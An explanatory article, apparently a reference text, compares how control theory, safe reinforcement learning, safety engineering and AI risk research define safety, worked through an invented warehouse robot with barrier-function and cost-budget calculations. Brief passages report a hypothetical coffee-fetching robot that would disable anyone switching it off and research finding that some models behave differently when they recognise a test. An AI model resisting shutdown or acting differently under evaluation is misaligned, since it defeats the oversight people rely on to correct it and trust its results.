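# What safety, robustness, alignment, exploration and reward hacking mean in control theory, robotics and AI risk research

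## The research communities and one robot to compare them on

Safety, robustness, alignment, exploration and reward hacking are technical terms in control theory, robotics, safety engineering and research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). People in all these fields build or study machines that act with little human supervision, and they increasingly work on the same machines. But they define the terms differently, so a reader who moves from one literature to another can misread a claim without noticing.

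Suppose four people each say that a robot carrying crates around a warehouse is safe. The control theorist means that if the robot starts in an acceptable state, it will never enter an unacceptable one. The researcher in safe reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error) often means that the average harm from accidents over many runs stays below a preset limit. The safety engineer from the car industry means that no unreasonable risk remains from faults in the electronics or weaknesses in the design. The AI risk researcher may be thinking of the language model that takes the robot's instructions, and whether that model could do serious harm at somebody's request or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it.

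One speaker's claim can be true while another's is false. A robot that bumps into somebody once in ten thousand trips may stay well within the average-cost limit and still violate the control theorist's guarantee. A proof about the controller can be correct but depend on the assumption that the brakes are sound, when one is actually cracked. Even with a correct proof and sound brakes, the robot will deliver solvent to the wrong person if its language model accepts the wrong instruction.

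### Four communities

Control theorists design feedback controllers, the rules that turn measurements into commands, for aircraft, chemical plants, power grids and robots. Engineers have worked on such problems for more than a century. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) dates adaptive control, the part of the field nearest to machine learning, to the 1960s, when engineers wanted aircraft and industrial regulators to keep working as conditions changed. A good result in control theory usually comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the system stays stable or safe. Optimal performance comes second, because many designs that are optimal on paper fail when the model is slightly wrong. The standard warning is John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*. Its whole abstract is "There are none", meaning that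 there is no amount of modelling error that LQG regulators, a popular kind of optimal controller, are all sure to tolerate.

Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) is much younger. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gathered scattered work, much of it from the 1990s and 2000s, and treated it as one subfield under that name. Safe RL researchers worry about damage because a learner that knows nothing about its task tries actions more or less at random, which is harmless in a video game but expensive on a robot. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reported that the literature had grown from tens of papers to more than a thousand in a few years, though Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still considered the field to be in its early stages compared with the long history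 of safe control. Like other reinforcement learning researchers, safe RL researchers judge a method by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard test tasks usually run in simulation.

Vernade and colleagues illustrate the difference in taste with a simulated running robot called the Half-Cheetah. A reinforcement learning researcher asks it to run as far as possible in a fixed time and leaves the gait open. A control theorist gives each of its six joints an angle to follow over time and checks whether the joints still follow those angles when friction or load changes. The two groups do mix. The IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading control theory meeting, has held sessions on learning since 2016, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, count 182 papers there from more than 100 institutions. Schoellig is also an author of the 2021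 review by Brunke and colleagues, which aimed to give both sides a common vocabulary.

Safety engineers judge whether a whole product, including its wiring, software, users and maintenance schedule, is safe enough to put into service. They usually don't design the controller. Their discipline developed around aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants after the Second World War, and the car industry's own standard for the safety of electronics, ISO 26262, was published in 2011. Safety engineers write down what the system must and must not do, then collect evidence from tests, analysis and expert judgement that it meets these requirements. They present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They succeed when an independent assessor accepts the argument.

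AI risk researchers study how very capable AI systems might cause disasters, up to and including human extinction, and how to prevent them. Small groups were working on this in the early 2000s. David Krueger, a long-standing member of the community and a founding research director at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, by including ordinary problems such as self-driving cars that crash. The community has since grown a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It concentrates on general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars, although Krueger gives them as an example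 of the problems the name was meant to include.

Success is hardest to judge in this fourth community. Its members test what AI models can do and tend to do, but Casper and colleagues report that some models now recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes a good result hard to trust. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety.

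### Ward's two communities, six years on

In *A tale of two research communities*, a short post published by the University of York in August 2020, Francis Rhys Ward (2020) pointed out that two groups were using the term "AI safety" for different work. One was safety engineers, who work with requirements and evidence. The other was an "AI safety/longtermist" community, which worried about AI as capable as people or more so. Ward knew both groups, having been on York's programme for assuring autonomous systems before moving to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values. The post was meant to introduce them to each other, and it is still a useful starting point.

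Parts of Ward's post have dated. Ward explained the newer group's concerns using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Ward added that this was the standard way of building AI. The remark fits game-playing agents better than the language models that most people now use, which learn to predict text before anyone trains them on a reward. The post mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that summer, only near the end, in a question about its possible consequences.

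The institutions have also changed. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes York's programme as a £12 million initiative with 26 demonstrator projects. The programme ended in 2023, and its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the research groups that Ward listed on the other side, closed in 2024. No government had an AI safety institute in 2020, but staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes have since contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

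The two groups also have more to do with each other. John McDermid, who directs the York centre, reviewed the British government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. The centre has since published a method for building safety cases for AI, which the foundation announced in *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. AI risk research also borrows from engineering. The glossary of the Singapore Consensus takes "specification", "verification" and "validation" from systems engineering, and some AI risk researchers now write safety cases for language models.

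Ward's two groups leave out control theorists and safe RL researchers, who work with robots every day. The published literature does not divide along Ward's line either. Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction of those papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, and the rest concerned matters such as engineering and cybersecurity. That count probably understates the AI risk researchers' share, since they publish much of their work on blogs and company websites.

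The post also uses "assurance" in two senses, which Ward does not point out. At York, the word means producing evidence that a system meets its requirements, but in a scheme from the AI company DeepMind that Ward recommends to both groups, it means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs.

### The warehouse robot

An imaginary robot makes these differences easier to see. It has a wheeled base and an arm, and it fetches crates in a warehouse where people also work. It drives at 1.5 m/s, about the pace of a brisk walk, and brakes at 3 m/s². These figures are not from a real product.

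The robot takes half a second to stop from full speed once its brakes engage, and it travels v²/2a = 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m in that time. Each tenth of a second between a person stepping out and the brakes engaging adds another 15 cm.

Staff tell the robot what to do in plain language, such as "take the blue crate to packing table 4", and a language model turns the request into steps that the robot can carry out. Researchers already build machines that work in roughly this way. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, models select an action, a controller computes the commands, motors apply them, and the sensors measure the result. In its example of a failure, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the hand may have moved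 too late, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which. The warehouse robot can miss a crate for the same reasons. It can also make every movement correctly but pick up the wrong crate, because the language model misunderstood the request.

A control theorist would look first at the robot's speed and brakes, and a safe RL researcher at how it learned to drive. A safety engineer would examine the whole installation, including the painted lanes on the floor, and an AI risk researcher would start with the language model.

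### States, policies and rewards

Control theorists and safe RL researchers describe the robot with nearly the same mathematics under different names.

| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | State | Position, speed, joint angles, load, where people are |
| Action | Input | Wheel and arm commands |
| Policy | Feedback controller | The rule that picks a command in each state |
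| Reward, to maximise | Cost, to minimise | Points for a delivery, penalties for delay or contact |
| Episodic task | Batch control | One delivery, after which everything resets |
| Continuing task | Continuous operation | A shift with no resets |

Shared terms and symbols can also mislead readers. In reinforcement learning, "continuous" usually describes states or actions that vary smoothly, such as speed, not a task without end. The letter *r* commonly stands for reward in reinforcement learning and for the reference signal, the path a system should follow, in control theory.

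The fields also use different notation for how one state leads to the next. Control theorists usually write a function plus a disturbance, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + ηₜ, where s is the state, a is the action and η is the disturbance, such as the effect of a patch of oil on the floor. Reinforcement learning researchers treat the next state as a random draw from a distribution p(· | sₜ, aₜ). Either form can describe the warehouse. When a disturbance has a known maximum size, it is natural to ask about the worst case, whereas with a probability distribution it is natural to ask about averages. This partly explains why the two groups guarantee different things.

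A robot could drive to table 4 by turning its wheels a preset number of times, which engineers call open-loop control. But if it were carrying a heavy crate or the floor were wet, it would end up somewhere else. A feedback, or closed-loop, controller measures where the robot is and corrects its course as it goes. Control theorists use "control" to mean this kind of steering, while AI risk researchers, including Casper and colleagues, also use it to mean containing models that may not be trustworthy.

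In reinforcement learning, the robot learns its policy by trial and error instead of having it written by hand. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good consequences more likely. One run from start to finish is an episode. The goal is to maximise the expected return, the average over possible episodes of R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy, whereas in ordinary operation the policy can stay the same while new measurements change the robot's next action.

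In an invented example with γ = 1, a delivery earns 10 points, each second subtracts 0.1 and contact with a person subtracts 100. A 40-second trip without contact scores 10 − 4 = 6. Driving more aggressively saves ten seconds a trip but touches somebody in one trip out of 200. This gains 1 point for speed and loses 0.5 points on average for contact, so maximising the average reward favours the aggressive driving. Safe RL exists largely because maximising an average can favour unsafe behaviour in this way.

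Companies use reinforcement learning on language models too. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word on a very large amount of text, then trains it further with reward. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the dominant methods for fitting models to human values. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. That prediction becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. When a program can check the result, as with computer code, developers can also reward the model for answers that pass the check. In the terms used for the robot, the text so far is the state, the next word or fragment of a word is the action, the language model is the policy and a complete answer is an episode. The reward typically comes once, at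 the end of the episode.

The warehouse robot may therefore run on two learned policies. One drives the robot and was trained with points for deliveries. The other interprets instructions and was trained on people's preferences among answers, few of which concerned crates.

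## Safety in control theory and safe reinforcement learning

Control theorists' definition of safety comes from computer science. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved about a program made of several processes running at once into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with limited room and another takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one, although neither mistake could injure anybody. Lamport later admitted to having stolen both terms from Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent processes as diagrams, where their formal meanings are very different.

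*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy P. In symbols, if a run σ is outside P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

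"The robot never drives into a worker" is a safety property, because careful driving afterwards doesn't undo a collision. "Every crate that somebody orders eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because a crate that hasn't arrived can always arrive later. Adding a deadline, as in "every crate arrives within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because the failure is definite once ten minutes have passed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so "deliver every crate without hitting anybody" can be separated into the two parts. A robot that never moves satisfies the safety part but not the liveness part.

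### Safe sets and barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, apply the distinction to machines that move continuously. They treat safety as staying inside a set of states, and liveness as reaching a target and settling there, known as asymptotic stability. They think control theorists have paid much less attention to safety than to stability. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, begin with the same definition but extend "safety" to cover stability too.

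To describe the safe set, control theorists choose a function h that gives every state x a number. The set C contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. C is forward invariant if a system that starts in C stays in C at all later times, and the system is then safe with respect to C. Those last four words are easy to drop in conversation, but without them the claim has no definite content. (The sign is a convention: Kushwaha and Biron write the safe set as h ≤ 0.)

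For the warehouse robot approaching a standing worker, the obvious choice is h = d, the distance between them. It fails, because a robot 10 cm away and moving at 1.5 m/s has a positive h and no way to stop. Bajcsy and Fisac call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which nothing prevents failure, as when a driver accelerates towards stopped traffic that is still some way off. The set therefore has to leave room for braking:

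h = d − v²/(2a)

Here v is the robot's speed towards the worker and a is its maximum deceleration, 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s the stopping distance is 0.375 m, so the robot is in the safe set if the worker is at least that far away.

The controller also needs a rule for staying in the set. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo showed that a set like this is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary, where h = 0. Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, so it lets a robot drive at full speed until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as it can. Some later researchers required that h never decrease anywhere in the set, which is far too strict. This robot would have to brake at full force whenever it moved towards a worker, even one 30 metres away.

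A control barrier function is a compromise. Ames and colleagues let h decrease, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero:

ḣ ≥ −αh

The dot means rate of change, and α sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. In the general definition, α is an increasing function, and a constant is the simplest case. If every state has an available command that satisfies this inequality, h is a control barrier function. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always chooses such a command keeps the system in the safe set.

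To turn the inequality into a limit on the robot, let u be the commanded acceleration. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

Substituting this into the barrier condition gives −v(1 + u/a) ≥ −αh. Dividing by −v reverses the inequality, and rearranging leaves

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α = 2 per second and a worker 1 m away, h = 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and the limit is 3 × (2 × 0.625/1.5 − 1) = −0.5, so the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. At the same speed but 1.125 m away, the limit is zero, so the robot may hold its speed. At 0.5 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 0.375 m at the full 3 m/s². Inside the safe set, αh/v can't be negative, so the limit never requires braking harder than that. Doubling α to 4 would make the robot brake later and harder. At 1 m, for example, it could still accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

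Engineers can apply this limit as a safety filter between any controller and the motors. The filter changes the original command as little as possible. If a learned driving policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the worker is 1 m away, the filter substitutes braking at 0.5 m/s². If the policy already brakes at 1 m/s², the filter leaves its command unchanged. For a machine with many joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the command closest to the original that satisfies all the inequalities.

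The filter does nothing to ensure liveness. If the worker stays in front of packing table 4, the robot slows, creeps forward and never delivers. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of deadlock among the open problems of barrier methods, along with cases where no command satisfies every constraint. Alpern and Schneider, however, give freedom from deadlock as an example of a safety property. Whether a stuck robot counts as safe therefore depends on whether deadlock, as well as collision, is one of the events the robot must avoid.

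### What the guarantee depends on

The proof about the warehouse robot holds only if its braking figure is right. If the brakes are worn and manage only 2 m/s², a robot at the edge of its supposed safe set, 0.375 m from the worker at full speed, will hit the worker at √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.375) ≈ 0.87 m/s, more than half its original speed. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier controller also pushes a system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors force it out, but that does not help here. Outside the set h is negative, so staying within the limit would require braking harder than a, which is already the most the robot can do.

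Sensing matters as much. If the camera overestimates the worker's distance by 0.2 m, the robot can be 0.175 m from the worker when its software calculates a distance of 0.375 m. It then hits the worker at about 1.1 m/s, even if its brakes work properly.

The set can also be wrong. The function above assumes that the worker is standing still, but somebody walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers half a metre in the half-second that the robot needs to stop, so the margin at full speed should be 0.875 m. However, if the designer assumes that every person might step towards the robot at any moment, the robot will be needlessly slow. Bajcsy and Fisac report that control engineers without good models of human behaviour have traditionally made such pessimistic assumptions, and that the machines were often overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

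Researchers are now putting barrier filters on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. In practice, these filters can fall far short of the theorem behind them. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) encloses a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm in five imaginary ellipsoids and uses a filter designed to keep them out of a sixth, drawn around an object that the arm should not disturb. In simulation, with the object still or moving in various ways, the arm hit it in 27.27% of runs with the filter and 65.62% without. The filter raised the share of runs that finished the task without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. A physical arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without.

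Agarwal explains why a filter with a safety proof still allows a collision in more than a quarter of runs. The proof assumes a stationary object, exact measurements, a safe starting state and commands that change continuously. The working system, however, estimates shapes from a depth camera, updates the object's position only every fifth control step, and carries out the policy's original command whenever the optimisation has no solution. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

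*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies the safety filter to the whole arm and anything it is holding. It recalculates h from depth measurements as the robot works, by solving an equation whose solution is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with an object the robot must not disturb, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The guarantee also holds only if the depth measurements never make an obstacle smaller than it is. Picking up an object doesn't fit well with defining safety as staying inside a safe set, because an object on a table is already touching the table, so the system is outside the set when the gripper closes. *VLPSA* relies on the barrier condition to bring the system back into the set as the arm lifts.

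Some bad outcomes are hard to describe as distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies filters that learn from camera images to recognise failures such as a bag spilling its contents. One such filter, which switched abruptly between the ordinary policy and a safe one, prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

### Budgets in place of boundaries

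Safe RL researchers often mean something else by "safe", and their usual formula did not come from accident prevention. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others below set limits. In safe RL the main objective is reward and the limited quantity is a cost that stands for harm:

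maximise E[Σ γᵗr(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

E is the average over possible episodes, c is the cost of each step and b is the budget. Learning under such a budget is called constrained reinforcement learning.

In the previous section's delivery example, aggressive driving earned a higher average reward than careful driving, even with a penalty of 100 for touching somebody, which happened once in 200 trips. A developer can instead remove contact from the reward and assign each contact a cost of 1. The aggressive policy then has an average cost of 0.005 per trip, which makes it unacceptable under a budget of 0.001, however fast it is, but safe under a budget of 0.01.

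Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this version is so popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore train as usual on a single number, reward minus λ times cost. Many algorithms adjust the weight λ during training. If λ stays too low, the policy can keep collecting reward while exceeding the budget.

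A limit on an average also differs from a safety property. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of runs, so each run either has it or lacks it. A budget of 0.01 contacts per trip applies to the average across deliveries, so no single delivery can satisfy or break it, and one collision with a worker doesn't show whether the robot is safe in this sense.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives, some of them stricter. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common constraints in detail. The table lists three of these, followed by two other criteria that are called safety.

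| Sense of "safe" | Condition | What it means for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b | Contacts per trip stay within the budget on average |
| Chance constraint | P(sₜ in C for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of trips have no contact |
| Every-state constraint | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | No moment of any trip goes over the limit ξ |
| Worst case | Maximise the lowest possible return | The worst trip that could happen is as good as it can be |
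| Relative to a baseline policy | P(J(π) ≥ J(π₀)) ≥ 1 − δ | The new policy π very probably scores no worse on average than the current one, π₀ |

The every-state constraint is the closest to a control theorist's safe set, and Wachi and colleagues relate it to barrier functions. Under the worst-case criterion, the robot's best choice is again never to move. Any trip past people could end in contact, so the worst possible 40-second delivery scores 10 − 4 − 100 = −94, while standing still for 40 seconds scores −4.

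Safety relative to a baseline matters when developers learn a new policy from records of an old one and want to be confident that the new one is no worse. J is the average return, so harm counts only to the extent that the reward includes it. If the warehouse currently uses the careful policy, which never touches anybody and scores 6, then the aggressive policy, which scores 6.5, counts as a safe improvement.

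An expected cost constraint can imply a chance constraint, but not the reverse. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per trip therefore makes contact on at most 5% of trips. But a robot that leans on somebody for ten steps in 4 trips out of 100 passes a 5% chance constraint even though it averages 0.4 unsafe steps per trip.

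Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point and extend an existing training method to handle chance constraints directly. They used it to train a humanoid robot to walk and a small drone to fly between waypoints without hitting anything. Their theory limits, with high probability, how far a policy can exceed its constraint during and after training, although they acknowledge that the version they ran on the robots does not meet all the theory's assumptions. Aaron Ames, a co-author, was also first author of the 2019 paper on barrier functions, which defined a safe system as one that never leaves its safe set. The 2026 paper allows the system to leave with a probability that the designer chooses.

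Researchers choose separately whether a constraint must hold during training or only afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists training-time safety and deployment safety as separate notions, alongside limits on expected cost, chance constraints and never leaving a set of allowed states. It concludes that no single algorithm handles them all. Gao and colleagues define a robot's safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation, but their definition does not specify whether the limits apply to an average, a probability or every moment.

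### Five light touches and five broken wrists

Suppose the developer gives every contact with a person a cost of 1 and sets the budget at 0.05 per trip. One policy brushes lightly against five people in 100 trips, and another breaks five people's wrists in 100 trips. Both average exactly 0.05, so both count as safe. Both also satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, since each makes 95 of 100 trips without contact. Neither satisfies a constraint that forbids contact in every state.

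Giving worse injuries a higher weight, say 1 for a light touch and 100 for a broken wrist, only partly solves the problem. The wrist-breaking policy now averages 5 and fails by a wide margin, but a policy that breaks one wrist in 2,000 trips averages 0.05 and passes. In a warehouse with 500 trips a day, that is a broken wrist every four days, which counts the same against the budget as 100 light touches over the same period.

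Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness "expectation myopia", because a policy's rare catastrophes can go unnoticed among many harmless episodes. Some researchers respond by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst share of episodes, but the result depends heavily on the size of that share. The policy with five light touches per 100 trips averages a cost of 1 over the worst 5% of trips. The policy with one broken wrist per 2,000 trips also averages 1, because its single injury is spread over 100 trips. A much smaller share, such as the worst trip in 2,000, separates them, but estimating anything that rare takes a very large number of trips.

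Chemingui and colleagues have the developer specify an acceptable spread of episode costs, then measure how far the policy's actual costs depart from it, which avoids estimating the rare cases directly. If the departure is too large, training ignores reward and only reduces cost. In simulated control tasks, this made violations during training rarer and less severe. To make the comparison stable, however, they cap each episode's cost at the budget. With a budget of one light touch per trip, a trip with two touches and a trip with a broken wrist get the same score. The method is therefore sensitive to how often episodes go over the budget, but not to how far.

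Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that an average cost also hides how violations are spread over time. They show two simulated paths with similar total costs. One stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row, while the other repeatedly crosses its edge, spending at most three steps inside at a time. They consider the long stay more harmful and also less useful for learning, because it gives the algorithm little information about where the edge is.

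Their metric is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average over batches, separately for the first, middle and last third of training. They tested five algorithms on standard simulated tasks and on a small new one, in which an agent tries to get near the centre of a circular forbidden zone. On the new task's two hardest levels, none of the algorithms settled safely on the best permitted route.

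EMCC separates long violations from short ones, which the average cost reported on benchmarks such as Safety Gym does not. However, it doesn't account for how severe a violation is. A wrist can break within a single time step, while a crate resting gently against somebody's sleeve might count as contact for fifty, and EMCC would rate the contact with the sleeve as worse.

### Who drew the set

All these definitions assume that someone, usually a designer, has already chosen h, or c and b, or the acceptable spread of costs. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model instead names the object to avoid, based on the scene and the instruction, sometimes from a short list of candidates. If it names the vase and the arm knocks over the glass beside it, the arm has not left the safe set. The system also doesn't represent the elbow and upper arm with ellipsoids, so they can hit the vase itself without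 violating any constraint.

The designer also chose to include only one worker and one distance in the warehouse robot's h. The robot can therefore block a fire exit, drip solvent on the floor or hand a box of blades to a visiting child while h stays positive. When the robot in the previous section takes solvent to the wrong person, a control theorist can correctly call it safe with respect to C for the whole trip.

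Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this difficulty for conversation as well as for driving. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The child takes a metal one and puts it in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that such constraints are hard to list exhaustively by hand, and they hope that large AI models can supply some of the missing knowledge. Work on robots is moving in a similar direction. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes filters that enforce semantic constraints, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. A learned constraint still depends on the examples and labels somebody chose, and a harm that appears in none of them stays outside the definition of safety. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find such omissions, but neither forward invariance nor a cost budget includes a procedure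 for doing so.

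## Safety in functional safety standards and automated driving

Safety engineers treat the search for overlooked dangers as part of the definition of safety. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition in safety engineering as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where harm means damage to people's health, property or the environment. Car industry standards use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", which means much the same.

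*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, links hazards to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. A box of blades on the warehouse robot's tray is a hazard. If the robot holds the box out to a visiting child, the child is in a hazardous situation, and any cut that results is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a hazard in an empty warehouse carries almost no risk.

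The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explains "unreasonable" in its car standards as "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". No formula produces this judgement. Fearnley and Habli point out that acceptable levels of risk differ between industries and uses, and that setting them involves value judgements. Two safety engineers can therefore accept the same accident estimate and still disagree about whether a robot is safe, whereas control theorists who agree on a model of the robot must agree on whether it can leave its safe set.

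### Looking for hazards

For a report by the US road safety agency NHTSA, analysts used two methods to look for hazards in automated lane centring, a feature that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they listed 24 things that the system does and asked how each could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they listed the commands that the driver and the software can give and asked when each would be dangerous if missing, unwanted, too late or too short.

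The analysts found five hazards with HAZOP and six with STPA. The extra one was that neither the driver nor the car is steering. They counted this as part of an existing hazard, a badly managed handover between driver and system, and kept a list of five. They then worked backwards from these hazards to possible causes and found 211 potential faults.

The same questions apply to the warehouse robot's stop command. The robot might fail to stop for a person, stop too late, or start again too soon. It might also stop when it shouldn't, for example on a ramp, causing its crate to slide off.

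Obi and colleagues apply hazard analysis to spoken or written instructions with a system called SafeGate. A language model examines each instruction at three levels (the task, the surroundings and the person served) for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. An operational hazard is a task beyond the robot's abilities. Consequential hazards cover deliveries of harmful substances, such as the solvent that the warehouse robot carried to the wrong person, even though all its movements were correct. Fixed rules then determine whether to authorise the instruction, reject it or ask the user a question. In tests on 230 instructions, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective instructions than the comparison systems and still accepted most harmless ones.

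They define an instruction as safe if the robot never enters a foreseeable hazardous situation while carrying it out. This is close to the definition in control theory, since it amounts to staying inside a safe set whose boundary comes from a hazard analysis. The weak point is the word "foreseeable", because the fixed rules are never applied to a hazard that the language model overlooks.

### What each standard covers

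IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people. A glossary from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on automatic protection working correctly or failing in a predictable way. A light beam that halts a factory press when a hand crosses it provides functional safety. A fixed metal guard also makes the press safer, but it isn't functional safety because the protection isn't automatic. itemis' *Functional safety* distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, from systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. Engineers can estimate how often random failures will happen and add spare parts or self-checks. They have to prevent systematic faults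 through careful development, because every copy of the product contains the same mistake.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is dated 2018, and Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists a successor to the vocabulary part as a working draft, with comments closed in March 2026. The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "malfunctioning behaviour" of a car's electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the car would be safe if these systems worked as intended. NHTSA followed this limit in its lane centring report, which excludes failures caused by poor maintenance and cases where the camera loses the lane markings in poor light although nothing in the electronics is broken.

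ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, which leaves a large gap in a car that depends on cameras and learned software. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is meant to fill this gap. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These insufficiencies arise when the specification is inadequate, for example because it sets too short a following distance, or when the technology performs too poorly. ISO's example of poor performance is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a highway. The circumstances that cause the mistake are called the triggering condition. The system has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, but the driver behind may still run into the car.

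The two standards also define a hazard differently. ISO 26262 defines it as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and ISO 21448 replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but it treats the two separately because they require different measures.

ISO 21448 has its own exclusions, including cyberattacks, eye damage from a laser sensor and deliberate abuse. It does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a steering assistance system that needs constant supervision.

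### The robot that stops too late

A worker steps out one metre in front of the warehouse robot, which is moving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². If the robot brakes at once, it stops after 0.375 m, with more than 60 cm to spare. Suppose instead that the worker is crouching and carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and that the vision software takes 0.6 seconds to recognise a person. The robot travels 0.9 m in that time. It then brakes correctly, but only 10 cm remain, and it hits the worker at √(1.5² − 2 × 3 × 0.1) ≈ 1.28 m/s.

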